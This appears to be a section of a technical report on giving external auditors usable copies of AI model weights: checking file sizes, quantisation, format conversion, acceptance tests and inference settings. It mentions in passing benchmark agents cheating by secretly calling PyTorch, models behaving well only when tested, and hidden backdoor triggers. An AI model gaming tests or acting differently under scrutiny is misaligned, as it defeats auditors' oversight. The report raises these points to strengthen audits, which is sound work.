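Llama 3.1 8B has 8,030,261,248 weights, so at two bytes each they should take up 16,060,522,496 bytes. Hugging Face's *Upload folder using huggingface_hub* lists four weight files from a copy of the model's chat version, totaling 16,060,556,314 bytes. The extra 33,818 bytes are about what the files' headers should take up. An auditor with the files could read the header lengths to check that they account for the exact difference.

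Because errors can cancel out in the total, the auditor should also compare the names and shapes. The declared architecture implies these arrays in each layer:

| Arrays in each layer | Expected shape | Bytes per array |
|---|---|---|
| self_attn.q_proj, self_attn.o_proj | 4,096 × 4,096 | 33,554,432 |
| self_attn.k_proj, self_attn.v_proj | 1,024 × 4,096 | 8,388,608 |
| mlp.gate_proj, mlp.up_proj | 14,336 × 4,096 | 117,440,512 |
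| mlp.down_proj | 4,096 × 14,336 | 117,440,512 |
| input_layernorm, post_attention_layernorm | 4,096 | 8,192 |

That makes nine arrays in each of 32 layers. With the two vocabulary matrices and the final rescaling, the whole model should have 291 arrays. If the files contained any more, the auditor would want to know what they were for.

The same method works on undocumented models. Hugging Face's *Upload LlamaForCausalLM* shows a Llama-type model, uploaded without a tokenizer, whose description consists almost entirely of "More Information Needed". Its configuration file specifies 26 layers, vectors of 4,608 numbers, 36 attention heads and 9 key-value heads. With its other settings, these imply 7,715,142,144 weights, or 15,430,284,288 bytes in BF16, exactly the total in its index file. An auditor could therefore be fairly confident about the dimensions without knowing who trained the model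 or on what data.

A weights file can have a harmless reason for containing more numbers than the model has weights. Hugging Face counts 137,022,720 numbers in its GPT-2 file, but the model has 124,439,808 weights. The other 12,582,912 numbers are copies of the attention mask, a fixed 1,024 by 1,024 array that is not trained but was saved for each of the model's 12 layers. The developer should list any such arrays in the declaration, or the auditor may waste time looking for an undeclared component.

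A repository's name sometimes misstates the precision of its weights. The name of the Llama repository with the four files ends in "bf16", but before a correction its configuration file specified 4-bit weights and its index gave a total of only 4,517,404,672 bytes. An auditor who relied on the name would have tested a less precise model than they thought.

### What quantised weights need

A developer that quantises a model stores its weights with fewer bits, and the auditor needs some extra numbers to interpret them. In the mislabelled copy of Llama, the software divided each matrix into groups of 64 weights. It replaced each weight w with a whole number q from 0 to 15, which takes 4 bits, and stored a scale s and an offset b for the group:

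w ≈ s × q + b

The software exempted the small rescaling arrays, which have no scales or offsets in the index. If each scale and offset takes two bytes, the sizes add up as follows:

| Part | Bytes |
|---|---|
| 8,029,995,008 weights at 4 bits each | 4,014,997,504 |
| A scale and an offset for each group of 64 | 501,874,688 |
| 266,240 rescaling weights at 16 bits each | 532,480 |
| Total | 4,517,404,672 |

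The total matches the index exactly, so the auditor can be confident about the group size and the exemptions. The scales and offsets bring storage to about 4.5 bits per weight, so someone who expected exactly 4 would think the file was too large.

Quantisation permanently loses information. If a group has a scale of 0.01 and an offset of −0.08, weights of 0.032 and 0.034 both become q = 11, and the formula turns both back into 0.03. Storing 0.03 in 16 bits takes more space but does not recover the original weights.

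Developers increasingly release quantised weights themselves. OpenAI published gpt-oss-20b in August 2025 with most of its weights in MXFP4, which groups weights into blocks of 32. Each weight is stored as 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6 with a plus or minus sign, and each block has an 8-bit power-of-two scale, for an average of 4.25 bits per weight. Only the experts are in MXFP4; the attention layers, routers and vocabulary matrices are in BF16. The experts contain about 19 of the model's 21 billion weights, so the package takes up about 14 GB instead of 42 GB.

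When a model's expert weights are in MXFP4, the files pack two weights into each byte and label the arrays as ordinary 8-bit integers. An auditor who just multiplied out the shapes in the headers would count only half the expert weights. The scales are in separate arrays with similar names.

An auditor whose tools don't support MXFP4 can expand the weights to BF16 and then compute gradients with standard software. The expansion normally adds no error because BF16 can represent each value exactly. The expanded weights still contain the rounding from MXFP4, so they differ slightly from the 16-bit original, if the developer has one. The auditor should at least receive the version that customers use.

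A format's name doesn't always show how its files store the weights. PaddleNLP's folder has "FP8" in its name, but the file is 15.0 GB, about right for two bytes per weight if a gigabyte means 1,024³ bytes. At the one byte per weight that "FP8" suggests, it would be around 8 GB. "FP8" may describe how the software runs the model, or someone may have rounded the weights and then expanded them. An auditor could tell from the header how the file stores the weights, but not whether they had already been rounded. The folder also keeps its scale factors in two JSON files, so an auditor who received only the safetensors file wouldn't have them.

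Safetensors already has labels for individual 4-bit and 8-bit floating-point numbers, and onnx-safetensors' *Source code for onnx_safetensors._safetensors_io* maps these to their ONNX equivalents. But in April 2026, Hugging Face still listed formal support for FP8 and block-quantised formats as future work. Until that support arrives, the declaration should give the formula for recovering each weight, the block size and direction, the order in which the file packs low-bit numbers, and the arrays exempt from quantisation. GGUF's support is further along, since it records a type for every tensor and already includes MXFP4.

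### Shards and hardware layouts

Developers usually split a large model into several files, called shards, with an index that says which shard contains each tensor. The split can be arbitrary. The BF16 copy of Llama has shards of 5.3, 5.4, 4.4 and 1.1 GB, while another copy on Hugging Face has shards of 4.98, 5.00, 4.92 and 1.17 GB. Software can load the same model from either set, but the files would have different hashes even if every weight were identical.

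Other packages are tied to a particular hardware layout. A company that runs a model on eight GPUs may cut each large matrix into eight slices, so that each GPU can load one slice and they can all work in parallel. When xAI released Grok-2 in August 2025, it published about 500 GB of files already sliced for eight GPUs and told users they would need that many.

An auditor with four larger GPUs, or with tools that expect whole matrices, would have to rejoin the slices, and this can go wrong without an error message. Suppose a developer stacks two small matrices, one with rows A1 and A2 and the other with rows B1 and B2, and gives each of two GPUs half of both. The first file contains A1 and B1, and the second contains A2 and B2. Joining the files end to end gives A1, B1, A2, B2 instead of A1, A2, B1, B2. The array has the right shape and number of weights, but the model won't work properly.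 A developer may also put a full copy of a small array in every slice, which can make the weight count too high.

The auditor should ask for whole matrices, which their own software can split to suit their hardware. Hugging Face plans to add functions to safetensors that let each GPU load only the part it needs, so developers should have less reason to split the matrices in advance. If the developer has only split files, it should declare how it split each matrix and the order of the pieces.

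### Putting the files in a container registry

Companies already use registries to distribute software in containers, which are bundles that run the same way on different machines. ModelPack, a Cloud Native Computing Foundation project, is an open standard for distributing AI models through the same registries. It packages a model as an OCI artifact, a set of labelled parts that any compatible registry can store.

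Docker, which makes the best-known container software, had developed its own format for models. The same registry can hold models in both Docker's format and ModelPack, but the formats use different labels, so a tool that reads one may not be able to read the other. CNCF reports that Docker's users can now choose ModelPack by adding "--format=cncf" to the packaging command.

ModelPack would help a developer deliver the weights, configuration and documents together, and an auditor could download them with familiar tools. But its labels identify only the kind of content in each part, so a part labelled as model configuration could contain a precise description of a private architecture or almost nothing.

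LM Studio, an application for running models locally, uses a simpler file called model.yaml, which records where to find a model and how much memory it needs. Its example lists the architecture as "mistral". Willison (2025), in *model.yaml*, liked the idea but found no evidence that anyone besides LM Studio was using it.

### Who controls the formats

Safetensors has belonged to the PyTorch Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, since 8 April 2026. The Linux Foundation holds the trademark and the code repository, and the project has published rules for how contributors can become maintainers. Its two main developers at Hugging Face still lead the daily work.

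GGUF became more closely tied to Hugging Face on 20 February 2026, when ggml.ai, the company behind llama.cpp, joined Hugging Face. gihyo.jp's *llama.cpp開発を牽引してきたggml.aiがHugging Faceに合流* (2026) reports that ggml.ai's projects will stay open source and community-led. The developers want llama.cpp to support new models almost automatically by using the definitions in the Transformers library. This could make llama.cpp and Transformers less likely to interpret the same model differently.

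Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say* reports that the US Justice Department has asked whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a fundamental distribution point for AI. Nvidia still expected to complete the deal in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). Hugging Face is planned to remain independent and not favour Nvidia's chips.

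Ownership of GGUF and safetensors should not stop an auditor from reading existing files, because both formats are public and anyone can write software for them. It could have more influence on which new number types and chips the maintainers support first. An audit contract should name the GGUF version, currently 3, or the version of the safetensors library that the developer used.

### How long the transfer takes

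A model with about a trillion weights at two bytes each would take up roughly 2.1 terabytes. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, the transfer time would be:

2.1 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits ÷ 10¹⁰ bits per second = 1,680 seconds, or 28 minutes

At full speed, a 10-gigabit-per-second connection would transfer the files in 28 minutes. Real connections rarely reach full speed, but at half that speed the transfer would still take less than an hour. At 1 gigabit per second it would take 4 hours and 40 minutes, which is a short time in an audit that lasts weeks. The auditor may have more trouble finding a machine with enough memory to run the model. A developer can't reasonably refuse to provide a copy because the files are too large to send, although it can point out that a thief with a 10-gigabit connection could copy them just as quickly.

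## Converting from a private format and testing the copy

A developer that trained its model with its own software may have no safetensors files or PyTorch code to hand over, so someone has to convert the model into a form the auditor's tools can use. The auditor then has to test the result, because a badly converted model often runs normally but gives slightly wrong answers.

### What makes a format private

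Some of the technical barriers to conversion are visible in documented software. NVIDIA's Megatron-LM, a framework for training very large models, saves checkpoints (copies of a model's weights) in its own layout. NVIDIA's *Exporting Checkpoints to Hugging Face Format* describes a separate converter for them, which needs part of Megatron to run. The chip maker Cerebras has its own library of model code, and its automatic converter works only between that library and Hugging Face's. The same tool updates older Cerebras checkpoints for newer releases, so a company's format may change between versions.

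A private format has similar problems without the public documentation:

- The files may load only in the company's own framework.
- The framework may join several weight matrices into one array, or use names that mean nothing to outsiders.
- The company's special GPU programs, called kernels, may do several operations at once on one type of chip.
- The model may use an operation that nobody has published.

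An engineer at the developer could overcome all of these given time, but the legal and commercial barriers would remain. The developer may have licensed some of its code from a supplier that forbids sharing it, or may not want to spend its engineers' time on an audit. Its main objection will probably be that the format contains trade secrets. Fast kernels reduce the cost of every answer the developer sells, and the way it splits and joins arrays may reveal how it spreads a model across its chips.

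An auditor can reply that they don't need the developer's fast kernels or its converter. A reference implementation can run without the kernels, and the developer can convert the model itself and keep the converter private. This is a good reply for kernels and layouts, but a weaker one for an unpublished operation, because the auditor can't run the model without some version of that operation.

### A conversion step by step

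Suppose a developer has trained a model with the dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B, and its in-house framework stacks the corresponding matrices from all 32 layers into a single array. The auditor wants the layout of Hugging Face's Transformers library, which has a separate array for each matrix.

| In the developer's file | Shape | Arrays the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| attn.qkv (queries, keys and values) | 32 × 4,096 × 6,144 | 96 |
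| attn.out | 32 × 4,096 × 4,096 | 32 |
| mlp.in (two matrices side by side) | 32 × 4,096 × 28,672 | 64 |
| mlp.out | 32 × 14,336 × 4,096 | 32 |
| norms (two per layer) | 32 × 2 × 4,096 | 64 |
| Two vocabulary matrices and the final rescaling | Three separate arrays | 3 |

The converter turns the developer's 8 arrays into 291, starting from a list that matches the old names to the new ones. For example, one slice of "attn.qkv" must supply "model.layers.15.self_attn.q_proj.weight" and the key and value matrices of the same layer.

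Next, the converter splits and reorders the arrays. It takes the slice for layer 15, cuts its 6,144 columns into 4,096 for the queries, 1,024 for the keys and 1,024 for the values, and swaps rows with columns. But a framework might instead store each key-value head next to the four query heads that share it, in eight blocks of 768 columns. Cutting that array the same way would produce three matrices with the right shapes but with queries, keys and values mixed together in each.

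The converted model's operations also have to match the original's. Some frameworks divide the query weights by √128 before saving them, so that the attention layer doesn't have to divide its scores every time. If the auditor's code divides again, the scores will be about 11 times too small, and each token will spread its attention much too evenly over the others.

Default settings cause subtler differences. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025) describes a competition whose organisers had to build the same models in PyTorch and in JAX, Google's framework. Both frameworks have a GELU function, which many models apply between multiplications, but JAX uses an approximation by default, while PyTorch uses the exact formula. For an input of 1, JAX returns 0.8412 and PyTorch returns 0.8413.

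The two frameworks also add different small constants when they rescale vectors, to avoid dividing by zero. PyTorch's default is 0.00001, and the default in Flax, a common JAX library, is 0.000001. The difference hardly matters for a vector whose numbers have a variance of 1, but if the variance is only 0.00001, the Flax result is 35% larger.

Someone then has to rebuild the graph, which usually means writing model code in the new framework, including the code for generating text, with ordinary operations in place of the private kernels. An engine normally caches the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recalculating them for each new token, and a mistake in the caching code can spoil long answers even if all the weights are correct. Finally, the developer runs the same inputs through the original and the copy.

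### MaxText's converter and its tolerances

MaxText, Google's open-source library for training language models in JAX, has a converter that follows most of these steps. According to MaxText's *Checkpoint Conversion Utilities*, adding a new model requires a list of matching names, a function to transform each array where necessary, a table of the expected shapes, and a Hugging Face configuration that exactly matches the architecture. MaxText also provides tools that print the names and shapes in each format.

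The converter works to and from MaxText for Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and gpt-oss, but only to MaxText for DeepSeek-V3.2. The list of supported models includes Google's open-weight Gemma models but not its private Gemini models.

MaxText's troubleshooting advice shows which conversion mistakes produce an error message and which appear only in the model's output. If a setting differs between the conversion and the later run, the software may stop and report that only 143 of 145 arrays match. If the converted model loads without errors but writes nonsense, the conversion probably reshaped the query, key or value weights incorrectly. If the model repeats itself, the rescaling weights are probably in the wrong places.

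According to the documentation, the converter uses the chat version's tokenizer for two small Gemma 4 models unless the user specifies the base version. A user converting a base model could therefore easily deliver the wrong tokenizer.

To test a conversion, MaxText runs the original and the copy on the same text and compares their probabilities for the next token. It measures the difference by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

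KL(P‖Q) = Σ p_i ln(p_i / q_i)

Here p_i is the original's probability for token i and q_i is the copy's. The result is 0 if the two agree exactly, and the unit is the nat. Suppose there are only three possible tokens, and the original gives them probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. For a copy that gives 0.68, 0.21 and 0.11:

0.70 ln(0.70/0.68) + 0.20 ln(0.20/0.21) + 0.10 ln(0.10/0.11) = 0.0203 − 0.0098 − 0.0095 = 0.0010

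For a worse copy that gives 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25:

0.70 ln(0.70/0.40) + 0.20 ln(0.20/0.35) + 0.10 ln(0.10/0.25) = 0.3917 − 0.1119 − 0.0916 = 0.1882

Both copies rank the three tokens correctly, so an auditor who compared only the most likely token would see no difference between them. MaxText's example command sets a limit of 0.015. The first copy would meet this limit, but the second would exceed it by a factor of about 12.

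The documentation gives a result for Gemma 2 2B. After the words "What is the", "difference" was the most likely next word in both versions, and nine of their top ten tokens were the same. "Change" and "percentage" appeared in opposite orders, but they had equal scores of 26.125. If the model computed its scores in BF16, which can only represent steps of 0.125 in this range, such ties are expected and the swap is not meaningful. The average divergence was 0.0004 nats per token and the largest was 0.0035, both well within the limit.

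An auditor needs both the average and the maximum that MaxText reports, because a copy that was perfect on 499 tokens and as bad as the second copy above on one token would also average about 0.0004. The auditor would also need longer texts, since the example command sets a maximum length of eight tokens. A wrong setting for the rotations that encode word order might do little damage at that length but a lot over 8,000 tokens.

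Some of MaxText's other tolerances are too loose to copy into an audit contract. A second tool compares the converted weights with a reference copy, and its usage example allows an absolute difference of 0.01 plus 1%. Many weights in a large model are around 0.02 or smaller, and under the usual rule for such limits, a weight of 0.02 could grow by half and still pass. If a conversion only renames and rearranges the weights, the auditor can demand exact equality. A third function checks whether two models predict the same tokens, and by default it allows them to disagree on 5% of tokens.

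### How often conversions go wrong

The fullest study of converter bugs, *Interoperability in Deep Learning* (Jajal, Kocinare and colleagues, 2023), surveyed 92 engineers and analysed 200 bug reports about the PyTorch and TensorFlow converters to ONNX. Of the 54 engineers who answered a question about problems with ONNX, 59% had encountered some.

In the bug reports, 74% of the failures were in node conversion, where the converter replaces each operation with ONNX equivalents. PyTorch's "max", for example, can return both the largest number in a row and its position, which takes two operators in ONNX. The converter crashed in 56% of the reports. In 33%, it produced a valid file, but the model behaved wrongly. These percentages come from bugs that people noticed and developers fixed, so they don't show how often a typical conversion fails.

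Jajal and colleagues also tested the converters directly, counting a mismatch if any output differed by more than 0.0000001. Among the conversions that produced a working file, they found mismatches in 20 of 2,593 conversions of real models and 320 of 1,244 conversions of randomly generated ones. Of those 320 failures, 312 contained sequences of operations that never occurred in the random models that converted correctly. The converters' own test suites contained very few of the sequences that the failing models shared.

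A private frontier architecture probably falls between these two groups. Its designers chose the operations sensibly, but the converter's developers have never tested them in that combination. A converter's good record on public models therefore gives an auditor little assurance that it will convert a private model correctly.

More recent work has found problems after conversion, in the ONNX Optimizer, a tool that simplifies a model's graph, for example by merging operations. *OODTE* (Louloudakis and Rajan, 2025) tested it on 130 well-known models and compared their outputs before and after. The optimiser crashed or produced an invalid file for 12 models, and 34 gave different outputs. Testing the optimiser's steps one at a time revealed 15 bugs, 14 of them new. Text models mostly gave the same results, which is reassuring for language-model audits. Auditors should still ask for the unoptimised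 file, since they care more about accuracy than speed.

The software that runs the file can also be faulty. *Optimization-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Compilers* (2025) reports 56 previously unknown bugs from two weeks of automatic testing, including 16 in ONNX Runtime, a common engine for ONNX files. *Revealing Compiler-Platform Interaction Issues in Deep Learning Pipelines through Cross-Layer Constraints* (2026) describes two compilers that accepted 1,012 models too large for the intended hardware without a warning.

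### Can AI agents do the conversion?

Auditors might avoid much of this work by having an AI agent rewrite the model code. *T2J-BENCH* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 63 sets of PyTorch code and asked for equivalent JAX versions, including a converter for the weights. An audit would more often need to convert JAX to PyTorch, but many of the difficulties are the same.

The researchers scored each attempt from 0 to 1 by multiplying the share of structural checks it passed by the average of two similarity measures, one for the numbers the model computed and one for its behaviour in full runs. Their own solutions scored 0.980. The best off-the-shelf agent, which used Anthropic's Opus 5 model, scored 0.676. It passed 93% of the structural checks but reached only 0.67 on numerical similarity, which means that much of its code had the right structure but computed different values.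 Giving it two more rounds of work reduced its score to about 0.60.

Simpler methods did much worse. In *Agentic Framework for Deep Learning workload migration via In-Context Learning* (2026), a model without examples or special instructions translated 18% of a set of network modules into code that ran and had the right shapes. Only 9% also gave the right numbers.

Agents improved when they could compare their work with the original. Feng and colleagues built a system that repeatedly ran the PyTorch code next to the new version and reported the differences, which raised one Opus 5 agent's score from 0.649 to 0.723. An outside auditor usually can't run the private original, which is a good reason for the developer to do the conversion, whether or not it uses AI.

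The researchers also had to prevent agents from cheating by writing JAX code that secretly called PyTorch, which would make the outputs match perfectly. They tested every submission on a machine without PyTorch or a network connection. An auditor should likewise run the copy offline at least once, because a package that secretly forwarded its inputs to the developer's servers would pass any comparison of outputs.

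### An acceptance test for the copy

The developer should record the reference outputs on its own system before anyone tests the copy. The auditor should choose at least some of the input texts, and the record should include their token IDs so that nobody mistakes a tokenizer fault for a fault in the model. For a model like Llama 3.1 8B, the logits take up about 0.5 MB per token at 32 bits each, and the vectors after all 32 layers take up about as much. A thousand tokens would need roughly 1 GB, which is small compared with the weights.

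The developer should also run its own system twice on the same inputs and report how much the results vary. If the original's log-probabilities differ by 0.002 nats between runs, rejecting a copy for differing by the same amount would be unreasonable.

Both sides can then compare the copy with the reference from the inside outwards. *Toward Reproducible Cross-Backend Compatibility for Deep Learning* (2025) proposes checks on outputs, layers and task results, and uses the layers to find the earliest point where two versions diverge. For each layer, the auditor can calculate:

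difference = ‖h_copy − h_reference‖ / ‖h_reference‖

Here h is the vector that leaves the layer, and the bars mean its length. If the difference is 0.002 after layer 14 and 0.4 after layer 15, the fault is almost certainly in layer 15. Later layers will also look wrong because they receive bad input. To test layer 16 separately, the auditor can feed it the reference vector instead.

Some internal values may differ even when the conversion is correct. A converter that reorders the rows of the query and key matrices, as the Transformers library requires for Meta's original Llama weights, also reorders the numbers inside each query, but the layer's final output should still match. The developer should list such changes, or an auditor who has agreed to look at particular internal values may read the wrong ones.

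| Stage | What the auditor compares | Reasonable pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Each array, after renaming and reordering | Exact equality, unless the number type changed |
| Layers | The vector leaving each layer | No sudden jump, and differences close to those between the developer's own runs |
| Logits | KL divergence at every token, on short and long texts | A limit on the maximum as well as the average |
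| Generation | Logits from a single pass, and from feeding in the same text one token at a time | The same limits as for logits |
| Gradients, if the audit needs them | The copy's gradients against recorded ones | Agreement within a stated percentage |
| Task scores | Individual answers, then the total | Few changed answers, and an equal total within the margin of error |

Feng and colleagues' results support testing generation separately. When they classified the failures of one agent, wrong outputs on a fixed text affected about 3 of the 63 tasks on average, while faults in generated sequences or the cache affected about 30.

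Auditors can partly check gradients without a reference by changing one internal number slightly, measuring how much the output changes, and comparing that with the change calculated from the gradient. This would expose a replacement kernel that computes the right output but has a faulty or missing gradient calculation.

None of these stages has an agreed pass mark. Jajal and colleagues point out that PyTorch's own export checker allows a difference of 0.0000001, while a well-known testing tool allows 0.001, 10,000 times as much. They call for research on how much error is acceptable. Until that is settled, the contract should state the limits in advance, because a developer can easily argue afterwards that any particular difference is harmless. The limits may have to be looser if the copy runs on a different type of chip.

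Converting the model back to its original format is an easy extra check, and MaxText supports it for most models. The weights should come back unchanged. However, a converter that swapped the keys and values in both directions would also pass, so this check can't replace running the model.

A developer could automate most of the test. *Enabling stable preservation of ML algorithms in high-energy physics with petrifyML* (2025) describes a converter for physicists' models that can also write scripts to run the old and new versions on the same inputs and compare their outputs. According to the paper, this isn't a comprehensive check but is likely to catch most ordinary faults. An audit package could include similar scripts, provided the auditor can substitute their own inputs.

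### Why an equal benchmark score isn't enough

Many engineers accept a converted model if its benchmark score stays about the same. Rane (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, tested this practice on four image classifiers and one text classifier. He converted each with up to four common tools and compared every decision the copies made with the original model's, on 7,854 images or 1,938 sentences.

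None of the 34 ordinary 32-bit conversions changed any decisions. Rane also tried 8-bit versions, which combine conversion with quantisation. Some lost so much accuracy that the problem was obvious. Four of the image versions kept their accuracy within one percentage point of the original but changed between 2.4% and 4.1% of the decisions.

One 8-bit version of the image classifier ResNet 50 was only 0.15 percentage points less accurate than the original. It corrected 102 of the original's mistakes and made 114 new ones, a net loss of 12 images out of 7,854. In total, though, it changed about 320 decisions. Roughly 100 of these went from one wrong answer to another, which doesn't affect the accuracy score.

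An auditor's findings could change in the same way. Suppose a model refuses 900 of 1,000 dangerous requests and a faulty copy also refuses 900, but the copy answers 30 that the original refuses and refuses 30 that the original answers. The refusal rate in the auditor's report would be right, but 30 of the 100 failures it listed would not occur in the original. The developer could reproduce only the other 70 and might dismiss the rest of the audit. A general benchmark might not include any dangerous requests.

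Rane found a way to detect changed decisions with only 200 examples. Before converting anything, he picked the 200 examples on which the original model's top two answers had the closest probabilities. He flagged any converted model that changed at least one of those 200 decisions. This caught all 46 versions that changed at least 0.5% of decisions on the full test and flagged none of the exact 32-bit conversions. With 200 random examples, the method caught 95% of the faulty image versions and 67% of the faulty text versions, though only six text versions were faulty.

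This is a preprint by one independent researcher, and its models are tiny compared with a frontier language model. The classifiers also made one decision per input, whereas a language model makes one per token. An auditor could adapt the idea by testing texts where the original's top two tokens are nearly tied. But in 16-bit arithmetic, even a good copy will sometimes swap the order of those two tokens, as the Gemma example did. The auditor should therefore compare the number of swaps with the number between two runs of the original, instead of rejecting the copy after one swap.

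Quantising a model to 8 bits sometimes requires sample inputs, which the software uses to choose the scales. In the study, Rane made two such versions of ResNet 50 with the same tool and settings but different samples, and they disagreed on 3.4% of images. If a developer quantises a model afresh for the auditor, the result might therefore differ from the version that customers use, even with the same tool and settings.

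### Translating every model into a standard one

*Differential Replication in Machine Learning* proposed training standard models to imitate private ones, which would avoid conversion. The imitation learns new weights from the original model's behaviour, instead of moving the original weights into new software as a conversion does.

The paper describes several ways to pass on that behaviour, depending on what the person training the imitation has access to. Without internal access, they can invent inputs, record the original's outputs and train on those. If they have the training data and the original's probabilities, they can train the imitation on those probabilities as well as on the original's choices. If they can also read the original's activations, they can train the imitation's middle layers to match them.

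The first method would protect the developer's architecture completely, which is probably the proposal's greatest attraction. But even for a simple loan-approval model, an auditor with that kind of access could query the original directly and avoid the imitation's errors.

The method fails for a white-box audit because two models can give the same answers for different reasons. A model might recognise when someone is testing it and behave well only then. An auditor reading its activations might find the signal for "this is a test". An imitation trained on that model's answers to test questions would behave well but have no such signal.

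Rare behaviour causes a similar problem. If a hidden trigger appears in one prompt in a million, and the imitation learns from 100,000 random prompts, there is about a 90% chance that none of them will contain the trigger. The auditor would then examine a model without the backdoor and might declare the original safe.

Matching the middle layers would help, but someone would first need to read the private model's activations, which would require solving much of the access problem that the standard model was supposed to remove. The match would also hold only for inputs similar to the training inputs, and it wouldn't guarantee that the two models respond the same way when an auditor alters their activations or fine-tunes them.

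The paper lists auditing as one of six possible uses but reports no experiment on it. According to the paper, the standard model must be large enough to reproduce the original's decisions. For a frontier language model, that could mean training another frontier model for every audit. Writing a slow PyTorch version that uses the original weights would almost certainly cost less, and the auditor could test it against the original layer by layer.

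## Recording the settings that shape a model's behaviour

A converted copy of a model can match the original's logits on every recorded text and still behave differently from the product that customers use, because those comparisons start from fixed tokens. In normal use, other software prepares the model's input and acts on its output, so an auditor studying behaviour also needs that software's settings.

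Suppose a user asks an AI agent about the weather in Tokyo. Most of the relevant settings affect the answer at some point:

1. The chat template and tokenizer prepare the input, which includes the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and descriptions of the available tools as well as the user's question.
2. The model writes out its reasoning. A reasoning-effort setting, such as "low" or "high", affects how much it writes, and the sampling settings affect which tokens the engine picks.
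3. The model writes a request to use the weather tool, in a format it learned in training. A program called a tool-call parser finds the request and converts it to a form that other software can use.
4. The harness runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation. If the conversation has become too long, the harness removes or summarises part of it.
5. The model answers, and the developer's safeguards may block the answer before the user sees it.

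An error in any of these steps can look like a fault in the model. Open-weight models provide the best evidence of how much these steps matter, because many companies run the same weights with different software.

### Kimi K2's missing tool calls

Kimi K2 is an open-weight model from Moonshot AI. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's test of the model on vLLM, an open-source inference engine, using about 4,000 requests. The same test on Moonshot's own service had produced 1,286 successful tool calls and no formatting errors. On vLLM, the model attempted only 248 calls, of which 218 succeeded.

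The engineer found three causes:

- The text should have ended with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Kimi's code accepted the option that adds this marker but didn't list it by name. As a security measure, vLLM passes on only the options that a model's code names, so it dropped this one without a warning. The model then often continued the conversation as plain text instead of answering.
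- Some conversations contained messages with no text. vLLM converted the empty text to a list, and the template printed the list's programming code in the middle of the conversation.
- Kimi's format labels a tool call with a name such as "functions.search:2", but the model sometimes wrote "search:2". vLLM's parser looked for the full stop, failed to find it and discarded the call. Moonshot's service makes this mistake less likely by correcting the labels of earlier calls before it runs the model.

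Moonshot then corrected the tokenizer's configuration and the template. In the next test, the model attempted 1,325 calls, of which 1,007 succeeded according to the article's table, or 971 according to its text. The weights had not changed, so an auditor who had recorded a hash of only the weights would have had no sign of the corrections.

Many of the remaining failures were calls to tools that weren't included in the current request. Moonshot's service prevents these with a component called the Enforcer, which stops the engine from picking tokens that would name an unavailable tool. vLLM had no equivalent. An auditor testing the model on vLLM could therefore correctly report calls to unavailable tools that Moonshot's customers never see. The auditor has to record whether such a component was running, or readers won't know whether the finding concerns the model or the service.

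Hosts also handle failed tool calls differently. Groq, which hosts Kimi K2, said on its forum, in *Moonshotai/kimi-k2-instruct-0905 errors with tool calls*, that it had changed its parser to detect more failed calls and return an error so that customers' software could retry. A harness that retries would record a success where one that doesn't would record a failure.

### Tests for companies that host a model

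Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) describes K2's performance as inconsistent across the companies that offer it. The vLLM engineer used Moonshot's verifier for his test. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* explains that the tool sends Moonshot's test conversations to another company's service and compares the replies with Moonshot's own, checking whether each one ends in a tool call and what the call contains.

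One of its measures is the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the other service's tool calls that came where Moonshot's service also made one, and recall is the share of Moonshot's calls that the other service matched. For the repaired vLLM version, precision was 81.96% and recall was 85.24%:

F1 = 2 × 0.8196 × 0.8524 ÷ (0.8196 + 0.8524) = 0.836

Moonshot's standard and "Turbo" services made slightly different numbers of calls (1,286 and 1,301), so a perfect score may not be a fair target. An auditor would need to know how the developer's service scores against itself. The vLLM article gives an "overall success rate" of 99.925%, but this counts every request that finished (3,997 of 4,000), including those with faulty tool calls.

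Moonshot later released a broader set of tests with Kimi K2.6. According to Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, many of the odd benchmark scores users had reported came from the wrong sampling settings. Moonshot's service now enforces a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 in thinking mode. The new verifier first checks that a host enforces such limits, then runs two image tests, a mathematics test, a tool-call test and a coding test. The mathematics test requires very long answers because short ones can hide faults in the cache or damage from quantisation.

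The whole process took about 15 hours on two servers with eight NVIDIA H20 chips each, which would be a small part of most audits. Moonshot hasn't published the coding test, so an outside auditor can't repeat the whole process. Moonshot also sells access to Kimi, so it gains if rival hosts look unreliable. Because its own service provides the baseline for tool calls, the tool-call test can't reveal a fault in that service.

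### One ignored setting in gpt-oss

The research company Artificial Analysis compared services that hosted OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, using questions from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. It ran the test 32 times on each service with reasoning effort set to "high". Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, reported the median scores and some of the causes:

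| Service | First score | Score on 20 August 2025 | Cause of the low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six services, including Cerebras and Fireworks | 93.3% | 93.3% | |
| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% | Not reported |
| Amazon | 83.3% | 80.0% | Not reported |
| Microsoft Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% | An old version of vLLM ignored the effort setting |
| CompactifAI | 36.7% | Not listed | Probably the company's heavy compression of the model |

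Azure's software accepted requests for high effort but ran them all at medium. This error lowered the model's score by about four questions in a 30-question competition. An auditor who recorded the requested setting would have wrongly written "high", so the record should include the text that the model actually received.

For gpt-oss, that text would show the error. OpenAI trained these models on a conversation format called Harmony, in which the effort level is a line in the system message, such as "Reasoning: high". Without that line, the model uses medium effort. OpenAI warns that the models won't work correctly without Harmony, and several of its other rules could affect an audit:

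- The system message contains the current date. An auditor who wants repeatable results has to fix the date, or the input will change every day.
- What most people call the system prompt goes in a separate "developer" message. A model that receives a conflict between the two should follow the system message.
- The model writes its reasoning in an "analysis" channel and its answer in a "final" channel. OpenAI didn't train the reasoning to the same safety standards as the answer, so an auditor who mixed up the channels could report harmful answers that the model never gave.
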